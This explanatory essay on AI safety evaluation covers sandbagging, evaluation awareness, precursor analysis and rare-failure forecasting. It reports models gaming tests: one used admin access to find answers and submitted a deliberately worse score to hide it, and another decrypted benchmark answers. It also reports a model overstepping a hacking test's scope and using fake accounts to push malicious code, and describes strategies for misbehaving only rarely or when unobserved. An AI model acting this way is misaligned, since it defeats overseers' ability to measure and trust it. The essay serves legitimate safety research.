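For estimating risk, removing the underperformance matters more than proving it. If a developer trains every model on a few correct solutions before measuring its dangerous abilities, the score should be closer to the model's full ability, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being trained to, and that their tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. Training on one kind of test also failed to reveal sandbagging that occurred only on another kind.

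In other ways the game was probably harder than real audits will be. The red team trained its models to sandbag without written reasoning that might give them away, and it designed honest models to look like they were sandbagging. In an easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't accuse any honest models.

Later work has had more success looking inside deliberately locked models. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that they had made to sandbag in four ways. They found that each model's early layers encoded the intention to sandbag along a single direction in its activations, which was then used by a later layer. Resetting that signal to its honest value at the right point between those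 layers restored the models' full ability. It is uncertain whether a much larger model that learned to sandbag by accident would store the intention in such a simple form. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from model to model and have trouble recognizing new types of deception.

### Looking for unprompted sandbagging

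Anthropic searched 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities for unprompted sandbagging. Of these, 403 came from the final version of Claude Mythos Preview and 597 from a version trained not to refuse, which took the biological tests. Another Claude model scored each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and a researcher reviewed the 20 high-scoring transcripts.

Most of the cases had ordinary explanations. In some, the model found a way to cheat but accepted a lower score rather than use it. Anthropic classified one case as possible sandbagging. The model had to train a system to make predictions, and it used its administrator access to find the correct answers. It could have submitted predictions with an error of almost zero, but it reasoned that these would look suspicious, so it submitted others with an error of 0.89.

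The model underperformed without being prompted to, but it did so to hide its cheating rather than its ability. The worse result still scored far better than an honest attempt probably would have. Anthropic had not seen this pattern in similar tests of its earlier models, though those models may simply have found fewer chances to cheat.

One such case in 1,000 is reassuring about sandbagging that leaves visible signs, but less so about the kind that Cedar practiced. The check relied on reading transcripts, and the auditors who read Cedar's transcripts found nothing wrong. Anthropic was also moderately confident that Mythos Preview was too poor at keeping secrets to hide a consistent goal from its alignment tests.

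*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure a model's willingness to sandbag. The researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions but tell it that the questions test whether it could falsify research. They also tell it that it has already answered 10 correctly, and that developers will remove abilities from any model that answers more than 10 correctly. As in Apollo's experiment, the prompt gives the model a motive to do badly. If the model then does badly, that shows it would sandbag if it believed the threat, but not that it has sandbagged on any real test.

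### Misbehaving too rarely for a test to notice

A model could also escape detection without recognizing tests, by deliberately misbehaving so rarely that it would probably not do so during testing but would in large-scale use.

Anthropic tested whether its models could do this on request. It told them to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name in a program, in 1% of attempts. It ran 4,000 attempts for each setting, so a model that succeeded would take the action about 40 times.

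| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random code in the prompt | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| A suggested way to make random choices | 14 | 22 | 18 |

Without help, Mythos Preview typically reasoned that 1% was very unlikely and so decided against the action every time. The most capable model was no better at this than the older ones, which is good news for testing. But the result covers only one kind of randomness, on short programming tasks. A model that misbehaved only when its instructions contained some rare feature would not need to generate randomness.

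### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to show it transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which is which. Researchers usually summarize the answers with *AUROC*, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

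In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

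Small choices of method can distort these scores. A question that worked well with one model could be almost useless with another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions separately for each model. They also found that every model they compared rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Taking most examples of real use from one company's models could therefore make recognition look easier or harder than it is.

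Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked, and a model could deliberately underperform on this test too.

Researchers can read a model's reasoning to see whether it brings up being tested without being asked. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. That finding came from the laboratory Neo Research,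 whose examples include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

A third approach is to examine internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six models, and all six contained a usable signal, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic removed scenarios that told the model about a test, then applied the tool at the start of each reply and looked for descriptions such as "safety evaluation".

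The 29% figure depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's individual replies and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. About 29% of whole conversations contained at least one sign that the model suspected a test without saying so. Most investigations by Anthropic's automated tester, each of which can include several conversations, contained a sign somewhere, though the tester sometimes discussed testing openly near the end.

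For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its staff's real coding work. Mythos Preview showed private suspicion of a test in only seven of about 2,700 replies, or 0.3%. That suggests the tool was not just finding such suspicion everywhere. It also weakens, at least in ordinary coding, the hope that a model unable to tell tests from real work would behave well in both.

Anthropic's newest system card uses a stricter measure. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, it counts only transcripts in which internal evidence connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice:

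| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 29%, which also includes suspicions that had no effect. If the models behaved perfectly in all of these transcripts, the rise from 32% to 43% would lower the measured rate of misbehavior by about 16%. That is too little to explain a large improvement, unless the models mostly recognize the tests in which they would otherwise misbehave. This is a real possibility, because Mythos Preview suspected a test especially often in scenarios about being shut down or about acting alone when the stakes were high.

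cheema's main complaint is that the system card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even whether it made it better or worse.

### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers can estimate this effect by suppressing the recognition and running the test again. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It recorded the model's activations on prompts about an agent that realizes it is being tested and on similar prompts about an agent that doesn't, then used the difference to find a direction in the activations that represents awareness of being tested. Anthropic then pushed the activations the opposite way while running its usual behavioral tests on the model. It did the same with directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when unobserved, and used unrelated directions as a control.

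The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

The ordinary tests had therefore understated some kinds of misbehavior. But even when its awareness of testing was suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in normal tests. Suppression had also modestly increased misbehavior in earlier models, so Mythos Preview would probably still misbehave less if awareness were suppressed in all three. Most of its improvement over the other two seems to be real.

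The method could understate or overstate the effect of test awareness. Anthropic could steer the model only weakly before its output began to degrade, so some awareness probably remained. The direction for tests may also overlap with a more general wariness, and a less suspicious model might be easier to talk into misuse for reasons unrelated to testing.

The method can work when researchers already know how the model behaves with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave in tests as it did with real users. By contrast, Leike found that removing training data that taught Claude Opus 4.5 to recognize tests made it less misaligned.

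### When recognition matters

A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behavior was little affected by their saying they were being tested. Anthropic likewise saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's alignment scores between the scenarios that made it most suspicious and the rest. Fable 5.1's cheating barely changed when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, but Fable 5.2's fell by four-fifths, so evidence about one model may not hold for its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) suggests the problem is growing at OpenAI too.

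When a model recognizes a test, its results can also look better or worse for reasons unrelated to good behavior. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model worked out that it was taking a test of web research, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them, which would inflate its score. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

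Improvements in test results are hard to interpret when models behave differently under testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, with effects on real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

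Sandbagging happens in tests, so monitoring real use can reveal it only indirectly. Monitoring could show a model doing work that it had failed to do when tested. Finding no such cases is weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, since most users never ask for the dangerous skills that a model might hide.

A clean result is more reassuring when the check is better at catching sandbagging. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags. If a check would catch 90% of sandbaggers and never flag an honest model, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. The same reasoning applies to alignment tests that a model can detect. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

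## Whether small failures give warning of large ones

Tests are a less reliable guide to a model's behavior when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Much of the evidence about AI risk therefore has to come from failures in real use, and nearly all of those are small. Small failures can warn of a catastrophe only if they share some of its causes, and safety engineers have argued for almost a century about how often they do.

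### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. The ratio became famous among safety managers, who draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them came to treat it as a law and believed that any cut in minor accidents would bring a proportional cut in major ones.

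The evidence for such a law is poor. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his ratio, and later researchers found different ratios in different industries. Severe accidents also often decline less than minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, American workers' compensation claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent, while claims above $50,000 became only 7% less frequent. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. Fatal crashes are too rare for that comparison to prove much, and a careful airline may record more of its incidents.

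Heinrich's ratio makes more sense for accidents that share a cause. If workers keep tripping over the same loose cable, one of them will eventually break a hip. Taping down the cable prevents both the bruises and the broken hip, but it does nothing to prevent an explosion. The ratio misleads when managers add up accidents with different causes and expect the total to predict the worst of them.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

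On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons From 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's low injury rate.

The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was low. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a July 2004 presentation in which the refinery's managers told a senior executive that the rate was the "best ever". BP counted a death as one injury, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 raised the rate no more than three sprains would have.

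Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and similar releases rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95% of its action items on preventing fires, explosions and leaks on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. A business plan dated March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's executives had considered stepping in, but held back because the injury rate had improved.

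The disaster began when operators restarted a 170-foot tower that separated flammable liquids. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge could not measure levels above nine feet, and it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid had reached 158 feet. The liquid overflowed, and some of it shot out of a tall vent stack. It formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

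Both parts of this sequence had happened before. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and operators had not reported it. The stack had released flammable material eight times, and at least four of those releases had formed vapor clouds near the ground that happened not to catch fire. The refinery had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

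At the CSB's urging, BP appointed an outside panel to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Falls and vehicle accidents come from hazards close to the worker, and simple measures such as guards, training and protective equipment prevent most of them. Preventing an explosion requires many controls to work together, including pipes, alarms, inspections and operating procedures. A company can therefore be good at preventing falls and vehicle accidents while controlling the risk of explosions poorly, as the panel thought BP had done.

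The panel credited BP with a fairly effective system for preventing personal injuries. But injury rates at BP's refineries did not predict how well the company was preventing explosions, even though the panel believed that most accidents of both kinds come from weaknesses in how a company manages safety. The panel had no comparable data from other companies, so it could not tell how unusual BP was.

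### Counting only the events that could lead to a catastrophe

A *precursor* is a smaller event that shares part of its causal path with a catastrophe. An overfilled tower, unlike a sprained ankle, is a precursor of an explosion. There are far fewer precursors than accidents, but the number of precursors is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

The oil and chemical industries have since adopted a voluntary standard along these lines. Its four tiers of indicators run from releases with serious consequences to early signs of trouble. The CSB found the tiers useful, but noted that only the first two have standard definitions and are expressed as rates. Companies therefore can't easily compare results on the early signs, which would give the most warning.

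Nuclear regulators estimate how close each event came to disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at 9% power, somebody closed off the valve in time, and the fuel was undamaged. Eighteen months later much the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power, and part of the core melted.

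The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. When a plant reports an event, analysts enter it into a model of the plant that contains the known sequences of failures leading to core damage. They treat everything that failed as failed, and give every safeguard that worked or was not needed its usual chance of failing. They then calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If a safeguard was broken for a month but nothing happened that required it, the analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose during that month.

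An event generally counts as a precursor if it carries at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage. If the chance is at least 1 in 1,000, it is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor had been producing power as usual, but analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, equal to the combined total for 6,000 events at the 1-in-a-million threshold.

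### A worked example for an AI agent

The company whose AI agent pays invoices could do something similar. Suppose the catastrophe is losing its whole balance to a fraudster who poses as a supplier and asks the agent to send payments to a new bank account. After the agent accepts the forged details, three more things have to go wrong. The next payment must be large enough to ruin the company (1%), the bank must fail to stop it (10%), and the company must fail to get the money back (50%). These probabilities are invented.

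| Event | Chance that it would have led to ruin | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on a small invoice | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Agent accepts forged details, but the payment is small | 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Agent accepts forged details for a ruinous payment, and the bank stops it | 1 in 20 | 0 | 2 |
| **All errors** | | 1,020 | 142 |
| **Sum of the chances** | | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The second row is 1% × 10% × 50%, and the third is 10% × 50%, because the payment was already large enough. Total errors fall sevenfold from year 1 to year 2, while the sum of the chances rises twelvefold. That sum is a rough guide to how many ruinous losses the company should have expected. It overcounts a little because it includes the chance that the small payments might have been large and also counts the large ones separately. Without the small payments, the figure for year 2 would still be 0.10.

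The company could estimate some of these probabilities quite well. Its books would show how many payments are large enough to ruin it, and the bank may know how often customers recover stolen money. The 10% chance that the bank misses the fraud is much less certain. A fraudster clever enough to fool the agent may also know how to get past the bank. If the bank checks payments with an AI model that shares the agent's blind spots, it might miss 60% of such cases, which is the share of one strong model's errors that another would miss, based on figures from Hossain and colleagues. The sum for year 2 would then be 0.72.

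The company also can't be sure how often the agent accepts forged details, because it knows only about the cases that somebody discovered. Different tricks may fool the next version of the agent, so last year's count may not apply to it.

This is even harder to do for the intrusions by Claude models in 2026. An analyst would need to know how likely it was that a compromised system controlled something critical, that the model would have used it, and that nobody would have intervened in time. No one has measured any of these probabilities. The intrusions may have been precursors of something far worse, but nobody can yet place them on the NRC's scale.

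### Risk assessment without a history of failures

The NRC's method belongs to *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which engineers break a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates along each path to an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this is difficult for AI. A power grid consists of generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody knows how to divide a neural network into such parts. New training can change how a model behaves, which makes old failure data less relevant. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also find a path to failure that its designers never considered.

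Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Multiplying three such bands leaves a great deal of uncertainty. If the likelihood of each of the three steps after the forged details could be anywhere from about a third of the company's best guess to three times it (capped at 100%), the 1 in 2,000 could be anything from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. An estimate this rough may be enough to decide which events to investigate first, but not to show that a system is safe.

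Wider bands do not help with a path to an accident that nobody has listed. In 2003 the Texas City refinery assessed its 80 greatest risks of a major accident, but according to the Baker Panel, the list included nothing about the vent stack's drum or the unit that later exploded. The CSB found that staff in another review had ruled out overfilling the tower as a credible scenario. They could have caught this mistake by checking the records of past start-ups, which is one reason to look for precursors in the data as well as in a list of expected accidents.

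### When a near miss looks like success

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which students and NASA staff judged the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

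A near miss is evidence both that a safeguard works and that it is needed. Suppose an engineer thinks a safeguard fails either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. If the safeguard then works once, the engineer's estimate of its chance of failing should drop from 30% to about 24%. But if the safeguard was expected to be needed once in ten years and has now been needed twice in one year, the danger has probably risen by much more than the safeguard's success lowers it.

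The mistake becomes easier to make with repetition. The CSB examined 19 earlier start-ups of the Texas City tower, none of which caused an explosion. That record is still consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 15% per start-up, but the operators had come to see a very high liquid level as a normal part of starting the unit.

The way people describe a near miss affects what they do next. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, and more after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. An AI company's report that "the monitor blocked the agent" may get a different reaction from a report that "the agent tried to delete the database, and one monitor stopped it", even if both describe the same event.

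### Whether dangerous AI would give warning

Some people who think catastrophe is unlikely in the near term expect AI to do many smaller harms first. They expect the damage from the worst accidents to grow roughly exponentially, as AI's abilities have, which would give people time to respond. How much time depends on how much worse each accident is than the last. Suppose the worst accident of one year costs $1 million. If each year's worst is ten times as bad as the last, there will be five accidents between that one and one that costs $1 trillion. If each is a thousand times as bad, there will be only one, costing $1 billion. The objection is that nothing ensures failures will get larger gradually, even if developers gradually make them rarer. Texas City also shows that an organization can have years of warnings without acting on them.

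Anthropic used a related argument, which it calls a *continuity argument*, in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were too poor at concealment to hide a dangerous goal reliably across an enormous amount of use. If one had been pursuing such a goal, somebody would have seen signs of it, and nobody did. So Anthropic's way of building models probably does not produce such goals, and a new model built in much the same way probably lacks them too.

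The last step depends on the new model being similar to the old ones. Mythos Preview was a larger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight. Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily lead to subtle or consistent misalignment. But it ran those experiments on much less capable models, so applying their results to Mythos Preview also depends on the models being similar.

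Anthropic also describes a case in which the continuity argument would fail. A model might decide that it must not be caught, and then do nothing wrong for months, or only things nobody would notice. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model had done this, because other models would probably have tried and failed first. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the continuity argument weak. It would be weak alone, but Anthropic combined it with alignment tests, monitoring and some study of the models' internal workings.

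The argument also depends on somebody noticing the signs. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report in August, doubts this because Anthropic had missed the intrusions, which were not subtle, until it searched old transcripts. thezvi also objects to Anthropic's reliance on a list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Having an answer to each is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody thought of. The refinery's list of 80 risks failed in this way.

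Anthropic treated the intrusions as a warning. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. It attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. The estimate rose even though no catastrophe had occurred, which is how precursors should work.

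The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a different reason to expect warnings. In a 2016 passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*, he argues that for a system with limited resources, learning human values will be much easier than faking them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. A system with bad values would then give itself away before it became good at deceiving, a scenario sometimes called a "sordid stumble".

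Those who expect Bostrom's treacherous turn reply that a weak system has good reason to cooperate, because resistance would get it shut down or retrained. It can often hide a bad goal just by behaving well. The Alignment Forum entry adds that many tasks reward capability, while few reward having exactly the goals a human would want. If so, a system could become skilled at concealment before it acquires good values.

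| View | What should come before a catastrophe | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Harms grow gradually | Accidents of increasing severity | A huge accident with no smaller ones of its kind |
| Clumsy deception comes first | Failed lies and cover-ups, then better ones | A skilled deceiver whose weaker predecessors never slipped |
| A strategic system gives no sign | Good behavior until bad behavior is likely to succeed | Systems with bad goals that keep revealing them early |

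A clean record fits the third view as well as it fits a safe system, so it can't show which is true. But some warning is still possible under the third view. A line of models that goes from being unable to hide a goal to hiding one perfectly must pass through a stage where it hides goals badly, unless a single new model skips that stage. Smaller steps between models therefore give developers a better chance of catching a model at that stage, and a jump like the one to Mythos Preview makes the stage easier to miss.

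The record so far seems to fit Goertzel's prediction better. When early versions of Mythos Preview concealed rule-breaking, they did it badly enough for Anthropic to find out. But the known cases are the ones somebody caught, so they would look clumsy under either view. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings could help decide between the two views, because researchers could use them to re-examine old models that seemed honest. Finding hidden goals in models that had never shown any sign of them would undermine both Goertzel's account and Anthropic's continuity argument.

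## Measuring the severity of rare failures

An error rate counts every failure equally, just as BP's injury rate counted a death the same as a sprain. An invented court ruling and a misspelled name each add one error. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the severity of every failure and reporting how many failures reach each level.

Suppose a company tests two agents for paying invoices, and each makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 payments. A single loss of $10,000 would leave the company unable to pay its staff.

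| Loss from one error | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, this loss or more | Agent B, this loss or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 500 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $100 | 450 | 390 | 500 | 400 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents have an error rate of 1% and a mean severity of $100 per error, so neither figure helps the company choose between them. They differ in how many errors fall in each severity band. The last two columns are *exceedance curves*, which give the number of failures at least as severe as each level *m*. At the company's threshold of $10,000, agent A has no failures and agent B has five. But the curves cross, and a company with a threshold of $1,000 would have preferred agent B.

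The data behind an exceedance curve usually run out before the catastrophic threshold. By the rule of three, agent A's record is compatible with a rate as high as 3 ruinous losses in 100,000 payments, or 30 in a million. To narrow that range, the company must either run more tests or assume something about the curve's shape.

### Borrowing a formula from seismology

Earthquakes get rarer by roughly the same factor with each step up in magnitude. Seismologists express this as:

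> log₁₀ *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*

*N*(*M* ≥ *m*) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more, *a* sets the overall number, and the slope *b* sets how fast the number falls as *m* rises. If *b* is 1, each one-unit increase in *m* cuts the number to a tenth. If *b* is 0.5, the same increase cuts it only to about a third, so a larger share of earthquakes is severe.

*ERRORQUAKE* applied this formula to the errors that 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models made on 10,000 factual questions. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3, and a largely invented answer, such as a nonexistent statute, scores 4.

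The paper's main example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, with almost the same error rate but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. If both slopes applied from a common threshold, an error two points above it would be 10^(2 × 0.467), or about 8.6, times as likely for DeepSeek. The paper's own counts do not bear this out:

| | Error rate | Slope *b* | Errors of 2 or more, per million questions | 2.5 or more | 3 or more |
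|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 69,424 | 11,028 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 99,975 | 18,291 | 4,260 |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 58.9% | 0.906 | 160,566 | 18,177 | 7,574 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 56,278 | 10,755 | 3,252 |

DeepSeek and Ministral made errors of 3 or more equally often. Their slopes differ so much mainly because DeepSeek's covers all its errors, while Ministral's covers only errors of 2.5 or more. If both start at 2.5, the slopes calculated from the counts are about 0.93 and 1.12, and if both start at 1.5, they are almost equal.

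The same problem could make a new version of a model look more dangerous than the old one. In the paper's full list, DeepSeek-V3.1 has a slope of 0.94 and V3.2 has a slope of 0.60, which suggests that severe errors became a much larger share of the total. But the two versions did not differ significantly when compared directly from a shared starting point.

The table's last two rows are a better example of the paper's point. Mistral-Medium-3 and Qwen3-Next-80B have similar error rates, but Mistral made more than twice as many errors of 3 or more (30 against 13, in about 4,000 questions each). After a correction for the number of comparisons, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how often they made such errors. So models with similar error rates can still differ in how often they make severe errors, but a count of errors above a fixed threshold is safer evidence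 of this than the slope.

The counts are probably too high. In a pilot check of 100 answers, the AI judges caught every answer that a human expert scored 3 or more, but the expert disagreed with most of the judges' scores in that range. The scale measures how wrong an answer is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it causes. An invented statute does no harm if nobody relies on it, and a fabrication that gets someone killed can't score higher than 4.

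*ERRORQUAKE* also reports that severe errors thin out more slowly in larger models, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope among 14 models of conventional design. But the correlation was +0.84 when the fit started at 1.5 for every model, and +0.79 when it started at 0.5. The paper's explanation is that larger models make fewer moderate errors relative to trivial ones, but a higher share of their worst errors are extreme. That may be right, but because the correlation changes sign with the starting point, it only weakly supports the idea that severity grows with capability.

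The smallest models did much worse in absolute terms. Gemma-3-4B had a lower overall error rate than Qwen3-Next-80B, at 39%, but made 19 times as many errors with a severity of 3 or more, about 63,000 per million questions. Choosing between the two by error rate would have favored the model that made severe errors far more often. However, one of the two judges often failed to score the small models' answers, so the scores may not be comparable.

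*ERRORQUAKE* fitted the slope of each model's severity curve on easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors rated 3 or higher in severity on hard questions. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The average slope was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, 0.92 and 0.96, but the hard questions raised the whole curve. To predict severe errors, a developer therefore needs to know how hard the questions in real use will be, as well as the shape of the curve.

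### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, offers a way to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models. A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query it nearly always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The evaluator can measure that chance before any harmful answer appears.

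The method starts with a sample of queries from the mix that the model will meet in use. For each one, the evaluator estimates the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, either by drawing many answers or by calculating from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The evaluator then converts *p* into a score:

> score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to queries too rare to be in the sample.

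An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a reduction of one-third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behavior |
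|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is that a set of a million queries would include one that produces the behavior in about 1 of every 15 answers.

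Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

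A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is small relative to the many orders of magnitude these probabilities span. Most of the tests also used a convenient proxy for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in a smaller test that sampled actual answers and checked them for a keyword. No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a developer who samples 1,000 queries and expects a billion would need to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

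### Finding small probabilities with fewer samples

Drawing thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with *importance sampling*, in which an evaluator samples from a source where failures are common and then corrects for the difference. They made an unsafe copy of a model by adjusting its internal activations, drew answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by:

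> probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe copy

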